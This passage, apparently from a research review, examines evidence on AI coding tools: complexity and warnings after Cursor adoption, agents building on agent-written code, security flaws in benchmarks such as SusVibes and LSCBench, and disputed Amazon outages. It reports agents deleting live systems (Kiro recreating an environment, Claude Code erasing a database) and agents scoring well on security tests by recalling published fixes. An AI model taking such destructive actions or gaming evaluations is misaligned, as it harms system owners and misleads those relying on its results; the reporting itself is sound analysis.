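| Lines added | +29% | +83% | +54% |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% | −10% (not significant) |
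| Complexity | +42% | +26% | −4% (not significant) |

Two-way fixed effects is an older method that can be biased when projects adopt a tool at different times. The Callaway and Sant'Anna method avoids that bias by estimating the effect separately for each month's adopters and then averaging. Many of these monthly groups had fewer than 100 projects, which He and colleagues suggest made the estimates too noisy to detect a real rise. Noise probably isn't the whole explanation, because the method's 95% confidence interval for complexity runs from about −23% to +20%, which excludes the main estimate of 42%. The two methods also adjust for different things, since Callaway and Sant'Anna's adjusts only for what a project looked like before it adopted Cursor. He and colleagues could not settle the disagreement and advise caution about the quality results.

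However, the effects were stronger in projects where the developers who edited the Cursor settings wrote most of the code, as one would expect if Cursor caused the effects.

### How much complexity slows later work

He and colleagues then built a second model to test whether complexity reduces later output. It compares the lines a project adds in one month with its complexity the month before, controlling for its size and recent activity. A busy month also makes a codebase more complex, so the model uses complexity from still earlier months to isolate the part that the latest work could not have caused.

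The paper states that doubling complexity cuts the lines added later by 64.5%. This appears to be an arithmetic slip. The model's coefficient is −0.718, and if both quantities are in logarithms, doubling complexity multiplies output by:

2^(−0.718) ≈ 0.61

Output therefore falls by 39%. Dropping the minus sign gives 2^0.718 ≈ 1.645, or a rise of 64.5%. The same error seems to affect the figure for warnings, which the paper gives as a fall of 50.3% when the correct fall is about a third.

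Another result in the paper supports the lower figure. He and colleagues estimate that adopting Cursor would raise the lines added by 184%, to 2.84 times the usual number, if complexity stayed the same. They calculate that complexity would have to rise by 328% to cancel this gain, and the corrected formula agrees:

2.84 × 4.28^(−0.718) ≈ 1.00

If each doubling really cut output by 64.5%, one doubling would be enough to cancel the gain (2.84 × 0.355 ≈ 1.01).

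Code complexity rose by 42% among Cursor adopters. Under the model, an increase of that size would later reduce the code they add by about 22% (1.416^(−0.718) ≈ 0.78), which would still leave output at about 2.2 times the usual level. Complexity therefore can't explain why the whole gain disappeared in two months, and He and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their break-even figure.

The researchers suspect that many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and used it less, although they had no data on how often anyone used it. If so, the added complexity remained in those projects' code after the gain in speed had ended.

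The 22% is an uncertain estimate of the harm because it assumes that the 42% rise is real and measures output in lines of code. Demirer and colleagues found that large increases in lines produced few extra releases, so a fall in lines may also harm users less than its size suggests.

### The same test with autonomous agents

Cursor made its agent the default only in February 2025, so many of these projects began with a less independent tool. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) repeated the analysis on projects that had adopted agents able to write whole pull requests. Most of those projects adopted the agents in mid-2025.

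| Effect of adopting agents | No earlier AI editor | Already used an AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that adopted agents | 401 | 117 |
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% |

Projects that already used an AI editor seem to have fared worst, with more complex code and no lasting gain in speed. But their code was already more complex than expected two months before they adopted agents, so something else must have contributed. That group also had only 73 comparison projects.

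*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same data to compare projects with and without saved written instructions for their AI tools, such as coding conventions or a description of how the program is organised. Among projects with no earlier AI editor, complexity rose by 53% in those without instructions and by 27% in those with them. Warnings rose 1.7 times as much in projects without instructions. Both groups made more commits after adopting agents.

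Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call their result a hypothesis because teams that write instructions for an agent may also review code more carefully or pay for better models. A firm with many projects could test whether a few pages of instructions can halve the problem by adding them to a random half of its projects. Instruction files take little effort to keep. In a separate sample of company projects, developers never changed 73.8% of them after first saving them.

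### Following 484,366 problems

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) traced problems to the commits that introduced them instead of comparing whole projects. The October 2026 version counts 484,366 problems in 302,579 AI-written commits from 6,299 projects, and 89.3% of the problems are code smells. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* cites the count from an earlier version, which was 484,606.

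Liu and colleagues found commits with an explicit mark of an AI tool, such as a bot's account name or a line crediting the tool as co-author. They then ran static analysis on each changed file before and after the commit. A warning counted as new only if it was absent before and was on a line the commit had changed. If a commit adds twelve lines at the top of a file, an old warning on line 40 moves to line 52 but does not count as new. Finally, they ran the analysis again on the latest version of each project and looked for the same warning next to the same code.

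The study found that 22.7% of the trackable problems were still there (24.2% in the earlier version of the paper). The problems came from only 9.1% of the commits, which introduced an average of about 17 each.

| Time since the AI commit | Problems tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

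Almost four-fifths of the newest problems were already gone, and the oldest were no less likely to remain. If developers removed problems at a steady pace, far fewer of the older ones would be left. The most likely explanation is that most problems either disappear within weeks or stay for a long time, though changes in the tools and projects could also affect the pattern. Some of the problems that vanished may never have reached users, because Liu and colleagues searched every branch of a project, including drafts that a reviewer might later have corrected or rejected.

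The 22.7% is also approximate. When two of the researchers checked 99 of the reported problems by hand, 86% were real. The accuracy figures they give for survival imply that the method missed 9 of the 48 problems that were still present and wrongly counted 6 of the 51 that had gone. If those error rates held for the whole dataset, the true survival rate would be about 16%:

(0.227 − 6/51) / (39/48 − 6/51) ≈ 0.16

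The sample is too small to treat 16% as a better estimate, especially since nearly half of its problems had survived. But it suggests the published rate could be several points too high.

AI tools also remove existing problems. Their commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 versus 432,748), but added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed. The comparison favors the tools a little because it counted removed problems anywhere in a file but new ones only on changed lines.

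### Why a survival rate needs a human baseline

Liu and colleagues did not run the same test on human commits, so we can't tell from their study whether AI code leaves more lasting problems than human code does. A survival rate of 22.7% would be worrying if the rate for human code were only 10%, but reassuring if it were 40%.

The kind of problem that survives also matters. In Stirling-PDF, a tool for editing documents, a maintainer removed an unused variable one day after Claude added it. In Firecrawl, which collects data from websites, an undefined variable that would crash the program stayed for 42 days. Both count as problems that disappeared, although the second was much more serious. A problem can also vanish because someone deleted the whole file, or survive because it is harmless and nobody wants to spend time on it.

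*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) comes closest to providing a human baseline, though it tracks lines of code instead of problems. It followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests until the end of 2025 and compared agent and human code within the same 215 projects. With every pull request weighted equally, an agent's line was 17% less likely to be changed at any given moment than a human's. When every line counted equally, a few enormous pull requests dominated the result and the difference was no longer significant. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agent code and 32.5% of those that changed human code.

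Those figures make it unlikely that teams were quickly throwing agent code away, though they don't show that it was sound.

*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 projects. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many changes as the human files. Over the whole study, they had about 0.36 bug fixes per file, compared with 0.56 for the human files. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* found the opposite, with bug fixes making up a larger share of the work on agent code. Sawada and colleagues sorted the changes with software that labels about 78% of them correctly, so their exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

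People made 83% of the later changes to the agents' files. If agent code becomes harder to maintain, people will therefore do most of the extra work, at least in projects like these. Sawada and colleagues also warn that a file with few changes may not be good. Developers may avoid it because they don't understand it, or the project may not really use it.

### Handing the code to a new developer

An experiment can avoid many of these difficulties by giving similar developers different code to work on. For *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) ran one with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. The researchers registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose their measures after seeing the results.

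In the first stage, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second stage, new participants each received one of the finished solutions at random and had to extend it without AI. Random assignment made stronger developers equally likely to receive either kind of code.

The second group of developers took about as long with the AI-assisted code as with the rest, and Borg and colleagues found no significant difference in the quality of what they produced. In the first stage, the median completion time was 30.7% shorter for AI users, though this comparison is weaker because that stage was observational. There was no sign that the time saved led to extra work for the next developer, but a small effect in either direction remains possible.

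Borg and colleagues ran the experiment in late 2024, before coding agents were common. Participants used tools that completed lines or answered questions, so developers decided which code to keep while it was being written. An agent may hand over a finished change that nobody has read line by line. The experiment also covered only one addition to one application, which is too little for complexity to build up as it might over a year.

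### More code, not necessarily worse code

He and colleagues' results mostly reflect how much code a project has, and the researchers attribute much of the rise in warnings and complexity to faster growth. Among projects that grew at the same pace, Cursor adopters' code was only 9% more complex. Their two models adjust for size in different ways, so subtracting 9 from 42 doesn't give the share due to growth, but the smaller figure suggests that individual pieces of code changed much less than the totals.

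Suppose the online shop's codebase would stay at 10,000 lines without AI but grows to 14,000 with it. Both versions have five warnings per thousand lines, so the total rises from 50 to 70. A study of whole projects would report a 40% increase. A study of commits would find that AI had added 20 warnings and that some of them were still there months later. But a developer changing one function may need no more time than before, as in Borg and colleagues' experiment. All three results can be correct even though the new code is no worse than the old.

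The larger codebase still takes more work to maintain. When the shop moves to a new version of its programming language, someone has to update 14,000 lines instead of 10,000. If the extra lines do something customers want, that work is a normal part of having a bigger product. If they don't, the shop has taken on technical debt, even though every function is clean. The second case is a concern because so little of the extra code seems to lead to extra releases.

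The comparison also depends on how closely developers supervised the AI. Those in Borg and colleagues' experiment shaped the solutions as they wrote them, while those on many of the small projects that adopted Cursor may have checked the code much less. The experiment is therefore better evidence about supervised AI code than about code from an agent working alone.

### When the next maintainer is an agent

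Agents increasingly build on code that other agents wrote. Two experiments from 2026 compare how well agents build on AI-written and human-written code.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) took problems from four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, and emptied the functions that the original developers later had to change. An agent rewrote the missing code until it passed the project's existing tests. The agent then had to solve the original problem twice, once starting from its own code and once from the human code. Both versions passed the same tests at the start, so a difference in the results should come from how the starting code was written.

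Testing four models on four benchmarks gave 16 comparisons. Agents did worse on agent code in 12 of them, better in three and equally well in one. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points. The average drop was 4 points for bug fixes, 6 for new features and 8 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

Differences in how the agent's and human versions handled bad input or errors predicted the difference in success better than the inherited code's complexity or length, neither of which explained it. For example, the shop's original function might stop with an error when a parcel has no weight, while the agent's version returns an empty value. If no test covers that case, both versions pass, but the next agent may write code that relies on the error, and its work then fails. When the first agent had made such a change, the odds that the next agent succeeded only with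 the human version were 1.83 times as high as without one.

This kind of change accounts for only part of the gap. Patel and colleagues used an AI model to examine failures on agent code where the earlier version had changed in this way, and the model traced only 20.6% of them directly to the change. Memorisation could also have favoured the human code. OpenAI found that models could reproduce some SWE-bench repairs from memory, and a memorised repair would fit the original code better than an agent's rewrite.

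Pan and colleagues measured separately how much awkward code and already broken code contribute to failures on later tasks. They built 100 chains of three tasks from 50 Python projects and tried five coding systems with two recent models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Agents attempted each later task twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from their own earlier work. They completed the task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. The gap was 4.0 points on the second task and 7.2 on the third.

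The results look worse when success also requires everything from the earlier tasks to keep working:

| Later tasks | Number | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Agent's code already failed an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Agent's code passed all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

In two-thirds of cases, the agent inherited code that was already broken, and it repaired the old fault only 1.9% of the time. That is a harsh measure, since nobody had told the agent about the fault. The fault also got in the way of the new work. On the same tasks, agents completed the new request 7.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own code than on the developers' code.

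The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code had passed every earlier test. Pan and colleagues also excluded cases where agents might have gained an unfair advantage by completing part of the next task early, and this made no real difference. Awkward code seems to have hindered the next agent little or not at all, while broken code hindered it a great deal. Cuadron and Gupta's longer chains showed a similar pattern.

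Patel and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because their agents did worse on agent code that had passed its tests. What the tests covered may partly explain the difference. Pan and colleagues tested the behaviour that each earlier task had asked for, while Patel and colleagues relied on the projects' existing tests, which could miss a change in how a function handled errors. Some of the code that Patel and colleagues counted as working would have failed a fuller set of tests. The tasks differed too. Pan and colleagues' reference changes had a median length of 17 lines, whereas some of Patel and colleagues' largest gaps were on changes to several files.

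In both experiments, ordinary measures of complexity were poor predictors of when agent code would cause trouble. This is hard to reconcile with He and colleagues' finding that complexity slows a project down. Agents may handle complex code better than people do, or two or three small changes may be too few for complexity to have an effect.

Agents still write a lot of code that would be awkward for people to change. *Needle in the Repo* (2026) gave coding systems 21 C++ tasks that tested whether their edits kept a program easy to maintain. The average system passed 36.2% of them and the best passed 57.1%. Patel and colleagues considered testing how well people build on agent code, but they would have had to recruit many developers.

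For a team whose next maintainer is likely to be an agent, these results make fixing broken behaviour more urgent than tidying code. Pan and colleagues' agents never saw the tests they were failing, so the faults went unnoticed. In a real project, a developer can write tests for each new behaviour, including how it handles missing or invalid input, before merging the change. If a later agent breaks that behaviour, the test fails while the agent is still working on the task.

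## Security flaws in agent-written code

A security flaw, or vulnerability, lets an outsider make a program do something its owner never intended. Security flaws are the clearest example of latent defects, because a program can do everything its users ask, pass every ordinary test, and still contain one.

Suppose the online shop asks an agent for a page where customers can look up their orders. A customer who opens the URL ending in `/orders/1042` sees that order, and the tests confirm that its details are right. But the page never checks whether the order belongs to the person viewing it, so anyone who changes the number to 1041 sees a stranger's name and address. Nobody reports the flaw, because honest customers look only at their own orders.

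Other flaws appear only for very unusual inputs. If one input in a million triggers a flaw, a thousand random tests will miss it 99.9% of the time, by the formula used for the shop's pricing mistake. Customers will rarely run into it either. But its rarity gives little protection against an attacker, who searches for that input deliberately and has to find it only once.

### Working code that fails security tests

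The SusVibes benchmark, introduced in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tests whether agent-written code both works and is secure. It uses 186 features from open-source Python projects. A human developer had first written each feature insecurely, and someone had later fixed it. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description of what it should do. One set of hidden tests checked that the feature worked, and another checked for the old flaw.

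In one task, the agent had to write Django's password-checking function. The secure version runs a fake check when an account has no usable password, so that every login attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version worked, but it returned immediately in those cases. An attacker could time the responses to learn which usernames exist.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark*, or LSCBench (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), extended the approach to seven languages and newer models. It turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks in which the agent must rewrite a function, a file or a larger part of the project. The six models produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and was secure for only 25.1% of the tasks.

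One task was to rebuild a service that imports settings from an uploaded archive. Kimi K3 wrote 207 lines and 33 checks of its own, and found and fixed a bug with corrupt archives. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it used a library's default loader, which runs instructions hidden in an uploaded file. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe loader.

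The table includes a newer SusVibes result from *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026). The last column is the share of working solutions that failed the security tests.

| Benchmark and model | Works | Works and is secure | Working code that is insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| SusVibes, GPT-5.4 | 93.0% | 28.5% | 69% |
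| LSCBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
| LSCBench, GPT-5.6 Sol with a security reminder | 87.6% | 46.2% | 47% |

The reminder was a single sentence asking for code that was secure as well as functional. It improved the results of three of the four models that Wu and colleagues tried it on by 16 to 22 percentage points, but those of DeepSeek V4 Pro by only one. Gains that large suggest that most of these models can write more secure code than they do unprompted. Even with the reminder, about half of GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions were still insecure.

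Models did best on memory safety, where 34.3% of attempts were both working and secure. The usual defence is a local check, such as making sure that data fits in the space reserved for it, which careful programmers include without being told. Models did worst where the defence depends on a policy that nobody had written down. Only 0.7% of attempts succeeded when the code had to withhold sensitive information, and 2.4% when it had to refuse to contact certain addresses. The reminder barely helped with either. This fits the finding in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* that agents most often leave a protection out.

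Neither benchmark shows that agents write less secure code than people. Both consist of cases where the original code had a flaw, so the original developers would have scored 0% for security. Wu and colleagues also favoured vulnerabilities with larger, more complicated fixes. The rates therefore apply to code where a flaw is easy to introduce and would be much too high for an ordinary pull request.

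Memory can also distort the scores. Compagna (2026), of the security company Endor Labs, found that some agents did well on security tests by recalling the published fix or finding traces of it in their workspace. Endor Labs now excludes the affected tasks from its scores, and Claude Fable 5.1 leads its ranking for both function and security. In LSCBench, memory sometimes lowered the score because agents reproduced the project's original code, including its flaw.

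Veracode sells security testing, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results, but its figures are milder. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) tested 11 new models on 80 tasks. GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate, at 68%, and six of the models scored between 50% and 53%. The average across more than 100 models over four years is 56%, and Veracode finds that it has not improved. At the end of October, *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Claude and GPT-6 models led.

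### Agents copy the flaws around them

In LSCBench, the code agents wrote was no less secure when they rebuilt a large part of a project than when they filled in one function. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code around a missing function can lead an agent to reproduce the original, flawed design.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the surrounding code affects the security of code that agents write. The researchers built 20 pairs of tasks from five real C and C++ projects. Both tasks in a pair ask the agent to fill in the same missing code, but similar code elsewhere in the project is secure in one version and insecure in the other. Five models attempted each task five times, and the researchers ran the resulting programs on an input known to trigger the flaw.

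On average, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower when similar code nearby was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91% to 42%. The gap was 7.8 points in a second experiment, where three models wrote new web applications next to existing ones that they did not need to read. For the first experiment, Sun and colleagues chose places with a known flaw and similar code nearby, so the 35.4-point gap does not apply to every change.

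Telling agents to follow the project's style, as many developers do, widened the gap in the C and C++ projects for all five models. Warning them not to copy bugs narrowed the gap but did not close it.

When Sun and colleagues showed the agents their own insecure code and asked whether it contained a vulnerability, the agents identified the right one 69.9% of the time. *Broken by Default* (2026) found a similar rate, 78.7%, for flaws that a mathematical solver had proved exploitable. A separate security review by the same agent could therefore remove many flaws before the merge. If GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 58 insecure solutions out of 100, caught 70% of them and repaired those correctly, about 17 would remain.

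That estimate is optimistic because Sun and colleagues asked the question only about code already known to be insecure. They did not measure how often the agents would raise false alarms. But standard scanning tools are a poor substitute for such a review. In *Broken by Default*, six of them together missed 97.8% of the proven flaws.

Repairing an old flaw is also more valuable than it used to be, because it keeps agents from copying the flaw into new code.

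### Flaws in real projects

For *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had installed a tool that records their work with agents. The tool also records whether a person or an agent wrote each line, which most field studies can't establish. The researchers ran Semgrep, a static analysis tool, before and after each commit and counted the security warnings that appeared or disappeared.

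| Who wrote the committed code | Warnings added per 1,000 lines | Warnings removed per 1,000 lines | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| People and agents together | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Agents, more than 99% of lines | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

When agents wrote code almost alone, a practice often called "vibe coding", they added nearly four times as many warnings per line as humans did. Code that people and agents wrote together was about as safe as human code. Close supervision may explain the difference, as it may for the AI-assisted code in Borg and colleagues' experiment. But warnings are not confirmed flaws, and developers may use vibe coding for different kinds of programs, such as web applications that give attackers more ways in.

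The human rate may also be too low. The rate of new warnings across all commits was 0.13, barely above the human rate, so vibe-coded commits can have supplied at most about 6% of the lines, though they came from 41% of the sessions. Some of the other commits must have been very large. If people used them to add whole libraries or data files, those lines would have produced few warnings and made human code look safer than it is.

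*Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) examined 4,022 agent pull requests that changed sensitive files, such as build scripts and server settings, and found at least one risky pattern in 38.9% of them. Most of the patterns (82.3%) involved outside software that a project fetches without specifying the exact version. If an attacker takes over that software, the project will download the harmful version automatically. Many human developers take the same risk, so the figure does not show that agents are worse.

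Nearly all of the most serious patterns were passwords and access keys written into the code. Sakib and colleagues judged 74 of these to be genuine, and people had added about two-thirds of them. Human and automated reviewers missed 60 of the 74 before the merge. Scanners are well suited to finding such secrets, and Bhati reports that GitHub now checks agents' changes for them and for known flaws before a pull request is final. GitHub says these checks have stopped hundreds of potential leaks and vulnerabilities since 2025.

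Some flaws in AI-written code have reached users. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* had linked 78 published vulnerabilities to AI tools by 24 March 2026, after scanning 46,831 security notices. The tracker starts from the commit that fixed a flaw, traces the flaw back to the commit that introduced it, and searches that commit for a mark left by an AI tool. An AI model then checks that the commit caused the flaw. Liu and colleagues traced a similar case, in which Copilot introduced a flaw that could let outsiders run commands and later helped to remove it.

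The 78 cases are a minimum, because only 24% of the security notices came with a fix that could be traced, and many developers remove the marks that identify code as AI-written. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, the tracker's Hanqing Zhao says that OpenClaw seems to be largely AI-written and has more than 300 security notices, but that his team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20.

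Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports 35 cases of security flaws in AI-written code in March 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. More AI-written code or a more thorough search for flaws would produce such a rise even if each line were as safe as before.

### Cheaper discovery helps both sides

AI has made flaws much easier to find, in old code as well as new. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that the public record grew by more than 100,000 vulnerabilities between January and mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. Many of these flaws would otherwise have stayed hidden and unrepaired, so the doubled count doesn't mean that software became half as safe.

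Attackers can use the same tools. A flaw is dangerous from the moment an attacker learns of it until users install the repair, so finding it early helps only if the repair comes quickly. Publishing the repair can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to see what was wrong.

Maintainers are not fixing flaws as fast as AI models find them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 others reported to maintainers. That is a repair rate of about 4%, though some reports may be recent and maintainers may have fixed other flaws without updating the ledger. Lawmakers have begun to require that flaws be reported and patched, but these requirements don't give maintainers more time to do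 the work.

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency repairs for two critical flaws, as The Next Web (2026) reports in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Security researchers had used OpenAI and Google models in audits to find the flaws, which human reviewers had missed. People probably wrote the faulty lines, because PHP dates from 1995 and most of its code is older than coding agents.

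News of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws first. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left unprotected, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). There were no reports of mass attacks.

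The defenders seem to have acted before the attackers, but website owners still had to install the repairs urgently, and some limited their own services, even if no attacker ever reached them.

Developers can run an AI security review on new code before merging it, which PHP's users could not do. At that stage no attacker has seen the code, and a repair means editing one pull request. Once the code is running on thousands of servers, the same repair depends on thousands of owners installing it.

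### Why a count of flaws is not a measure of loss

Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, or about 1,400 in every 100,000, according to VulnCheck figures reported by Clubic. That share has stayed roughly constant while the total has more than doubled, so the number of exploited flaws has probably more than doubled too. That number could rise further, since attackers may still exploit recently published flaws.

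The damage also varies enormously from one flaw to another. If flaw *i* has a probability *pᵢ* of being exploited and would then cost *Lᵢ*, the expected loss from all flaws is:

expected loss = Σ *pᵢ* × *Lᵢ*

Suppose the shop has 40 flaws in a stock-keeping program that only its staff can reach. Each has a 0.1% chance of being exploited and would cost £5,000 if it were, so their total expected cost is £200. Anyone on the internet can reach the single flaw in the order page. If that flaw has a 5% chance of being exploited and a leak of customer data would cost £200,000, its expected cost is £10,000. Counting flaws would make the stock program look 40 times worse than the order page, although its expected cost is one-fiftieth as large.

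Some recorded flaws don't exist. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 vulnerabilities published from one GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented vulnerabilities still reached the US government's official database, and one received the maximum severity score.

A low exploitation rate can also understate the risk of AI-written code, because many projects may share the same flaw. Hanqing Zhao warns that an attacker who finds a mistake that a popular model tends to repeat can search thousands of projects for it. In LSCBench, all six models failed to produce code that was both working and secure on the same 252 of the 450 tasks. If attackers learn to exploit such patterns, many firms could suffer losses in the same week.

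The 1.4% is also a poor guide to the risk in a firm's private code, because it covers publicly recorded flaws, most of them in widely used software. Nobody publishes a notice about a flaw in the shop's order page, and the shop may learn of it only when a customer's data is offered for sale.

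## Production failures: the dispute over Amazon's 2026 outages

Customers notice an outage within minutes, whereas a security flaw can stay hidden for years. But the cause of an outage can still be hard to establish, especially for outsiders. In early 2026, journalists linked several failures at Amazon to AI tools, and Amazon disputed the reports in two published statements. Neither the reports nor the statements show that a shortcut caused any of the failures.

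### What failed

| Date | What failed | Reported duration and loss |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | A cost-tracking tool for cloud customers in mainland China | 13 hours |
| 2 March 2026 | Delivery times shown at checkout | 1.6 million errors, 120,000 lost orders |
| 5 March 2026 | Checkout, prices and account pages | About 6 hours, 6.3 million lost orders |

The December failure was at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

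Both March failures affected the shopping site. The loss figures come from internal documents, and Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* repeats them from other outlets. Some lost orders may not be lost sales, because the customer may come back the next day. The reports don't give the losses in money.

The 5 March outage began at about 2 p.m. Eastern time and had nearly ended by 8:16 p.m., according to Insurance Journal (2026). Amazon blamed "a software code deployment", which could mean code written by a person or an agent.

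### Two accounts of the part AI played

Amazon attributed the December failure to "user error", a role with the wrong access rights, and said no customer had asked about it. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports that AWS also called the involvement of its AI tool, Kiro, a coincidence and pointed out that Kiro requests authorisation by default. But TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that the tool's output did not get the approval that a human worker's output normally would. These accounts are compatible, since an engineer could have given Kiro too much access and Kiro could then have made a bad decision with it.

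The Financial Times also reported a second AWS outage involving AI. Amazon called the claim "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute was about which part of the company had failed.

The March dispute began with a document that Amazon staff prepared for a meeting about the outages. It listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Someone deleted the reference before the meeting. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both CNBC and the Financial Times saw the original wording. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the shopping site's infrastructure, told staff that Amazon had not fully established safeguards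 for generative AI.

Amazon replied that only one of the outages discussed at the meeting had involved an AI tool, and that none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

Amazon's denial and the document could both be accurate. The denial covers outages from a single week, while the document described a trend over several months. The denial also concerns "AI-written code", which is a narrower category than the document's "AI-assisted changes". If an engineer asks an agent which setting to change and then changes it by hand, the change is AI-assisted but contains no AI-written code.

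Amazon's claim that the cause of the one AI-linked outage was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept. The wiki was out of date and the engineer should have checked, but the tool still gave the bad advice. Amazon's statement also does not identify the outage, and the cost depends heavily on which one it was. The 2 March failure accounts for less than 2% of the lost orders reported for the two days, and the 5 March failure accounts for the rest.

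Quinn (2026) argues in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Amazon credits AI for successes and blames its engineers for failures. Quinn does not think the outages were unusually frequent or severe, and praises how AWS normally explains its failures.

The published explanation of a larger AWS outage in October 2025 named a mechanism that engineers can examine, whereas Amazon's March statement gives no comparable sequence of events. *AI code quality* (Hall, 2026) recounts that the published cause of the October outage was a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which processes finish. The fault erased the network address of a database service and did not involve AI-written code.

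### What Amazon changed

After the December failure, AWS required peer review for access to live systems. The March changes are more disputed. Canadian Occupational Safety describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 of the most important retail systems, with extra approvals, fuller documentation and automated reliability checks. NDTV reports that engineers needed two reviews before deploying a change. Treadwell called the approach "controlled friction".

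Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It told Canadian Occupational Safety that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior colleague to approve every AI-assisted change. The denial doesn't contradict the reports of a reset if the new rules applied to every change on a critical system, whether written with or without AI.

The count of lost orders doesn't include the cost of such rules. If 335 systems need a second reviewer for three months, the firm pays for many hours of checking, including on changes that don't involve AI.

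### Why the cause is hard to assign

Failures like these usually require several things to go wrong together. An agent proposes a harmful change, its access rights allow the change, the person approving it doesn't object, and the deployment system sends it everywhere at once. If any one of these went differently, the outage might be much smaller or not happen at all. Each is therefore a cause, and there is no natural way to divide the loss among them.

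Amazon argued that the December failure could have happened with any developer tool or with manual action. That is probably true, but AI could still have made the failure more likely. Suppose people and agents have the same excessive access rights, and that people wrongly delete a live system once in 10,000 tasks while agents do so ten times. Fixing the access rights would prevent all these deletions, but without that fix, using agents makes a deletion ten times as likely. A firm deciding whether to use agents needs to know how their failure rate compares with people's, and Amazon has not published that comparison.

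"User error" is also nearly always available as an explanation. Chung and Hassan found that people authorised almost all merges, so in most failures involving agent code, a person will have approved the change. That person may have seen only the changed lines and a set of passing tests.

Even a candid account may not isolate one cause. Nolan describes how Claude Code deleted a live website and a database with years of course data while the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using it to update the site. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation failed to distinguish real systems from duplicates it could remove. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it make the changes without the usual safety checks. The setup mistake, the agent and the missing checks all contributed. The deletion also looks more like an honest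 mistake than a shortcut, since the agent seems to have been trying to remove duplicates.

### Faros: more incidents at times of heavy AI use

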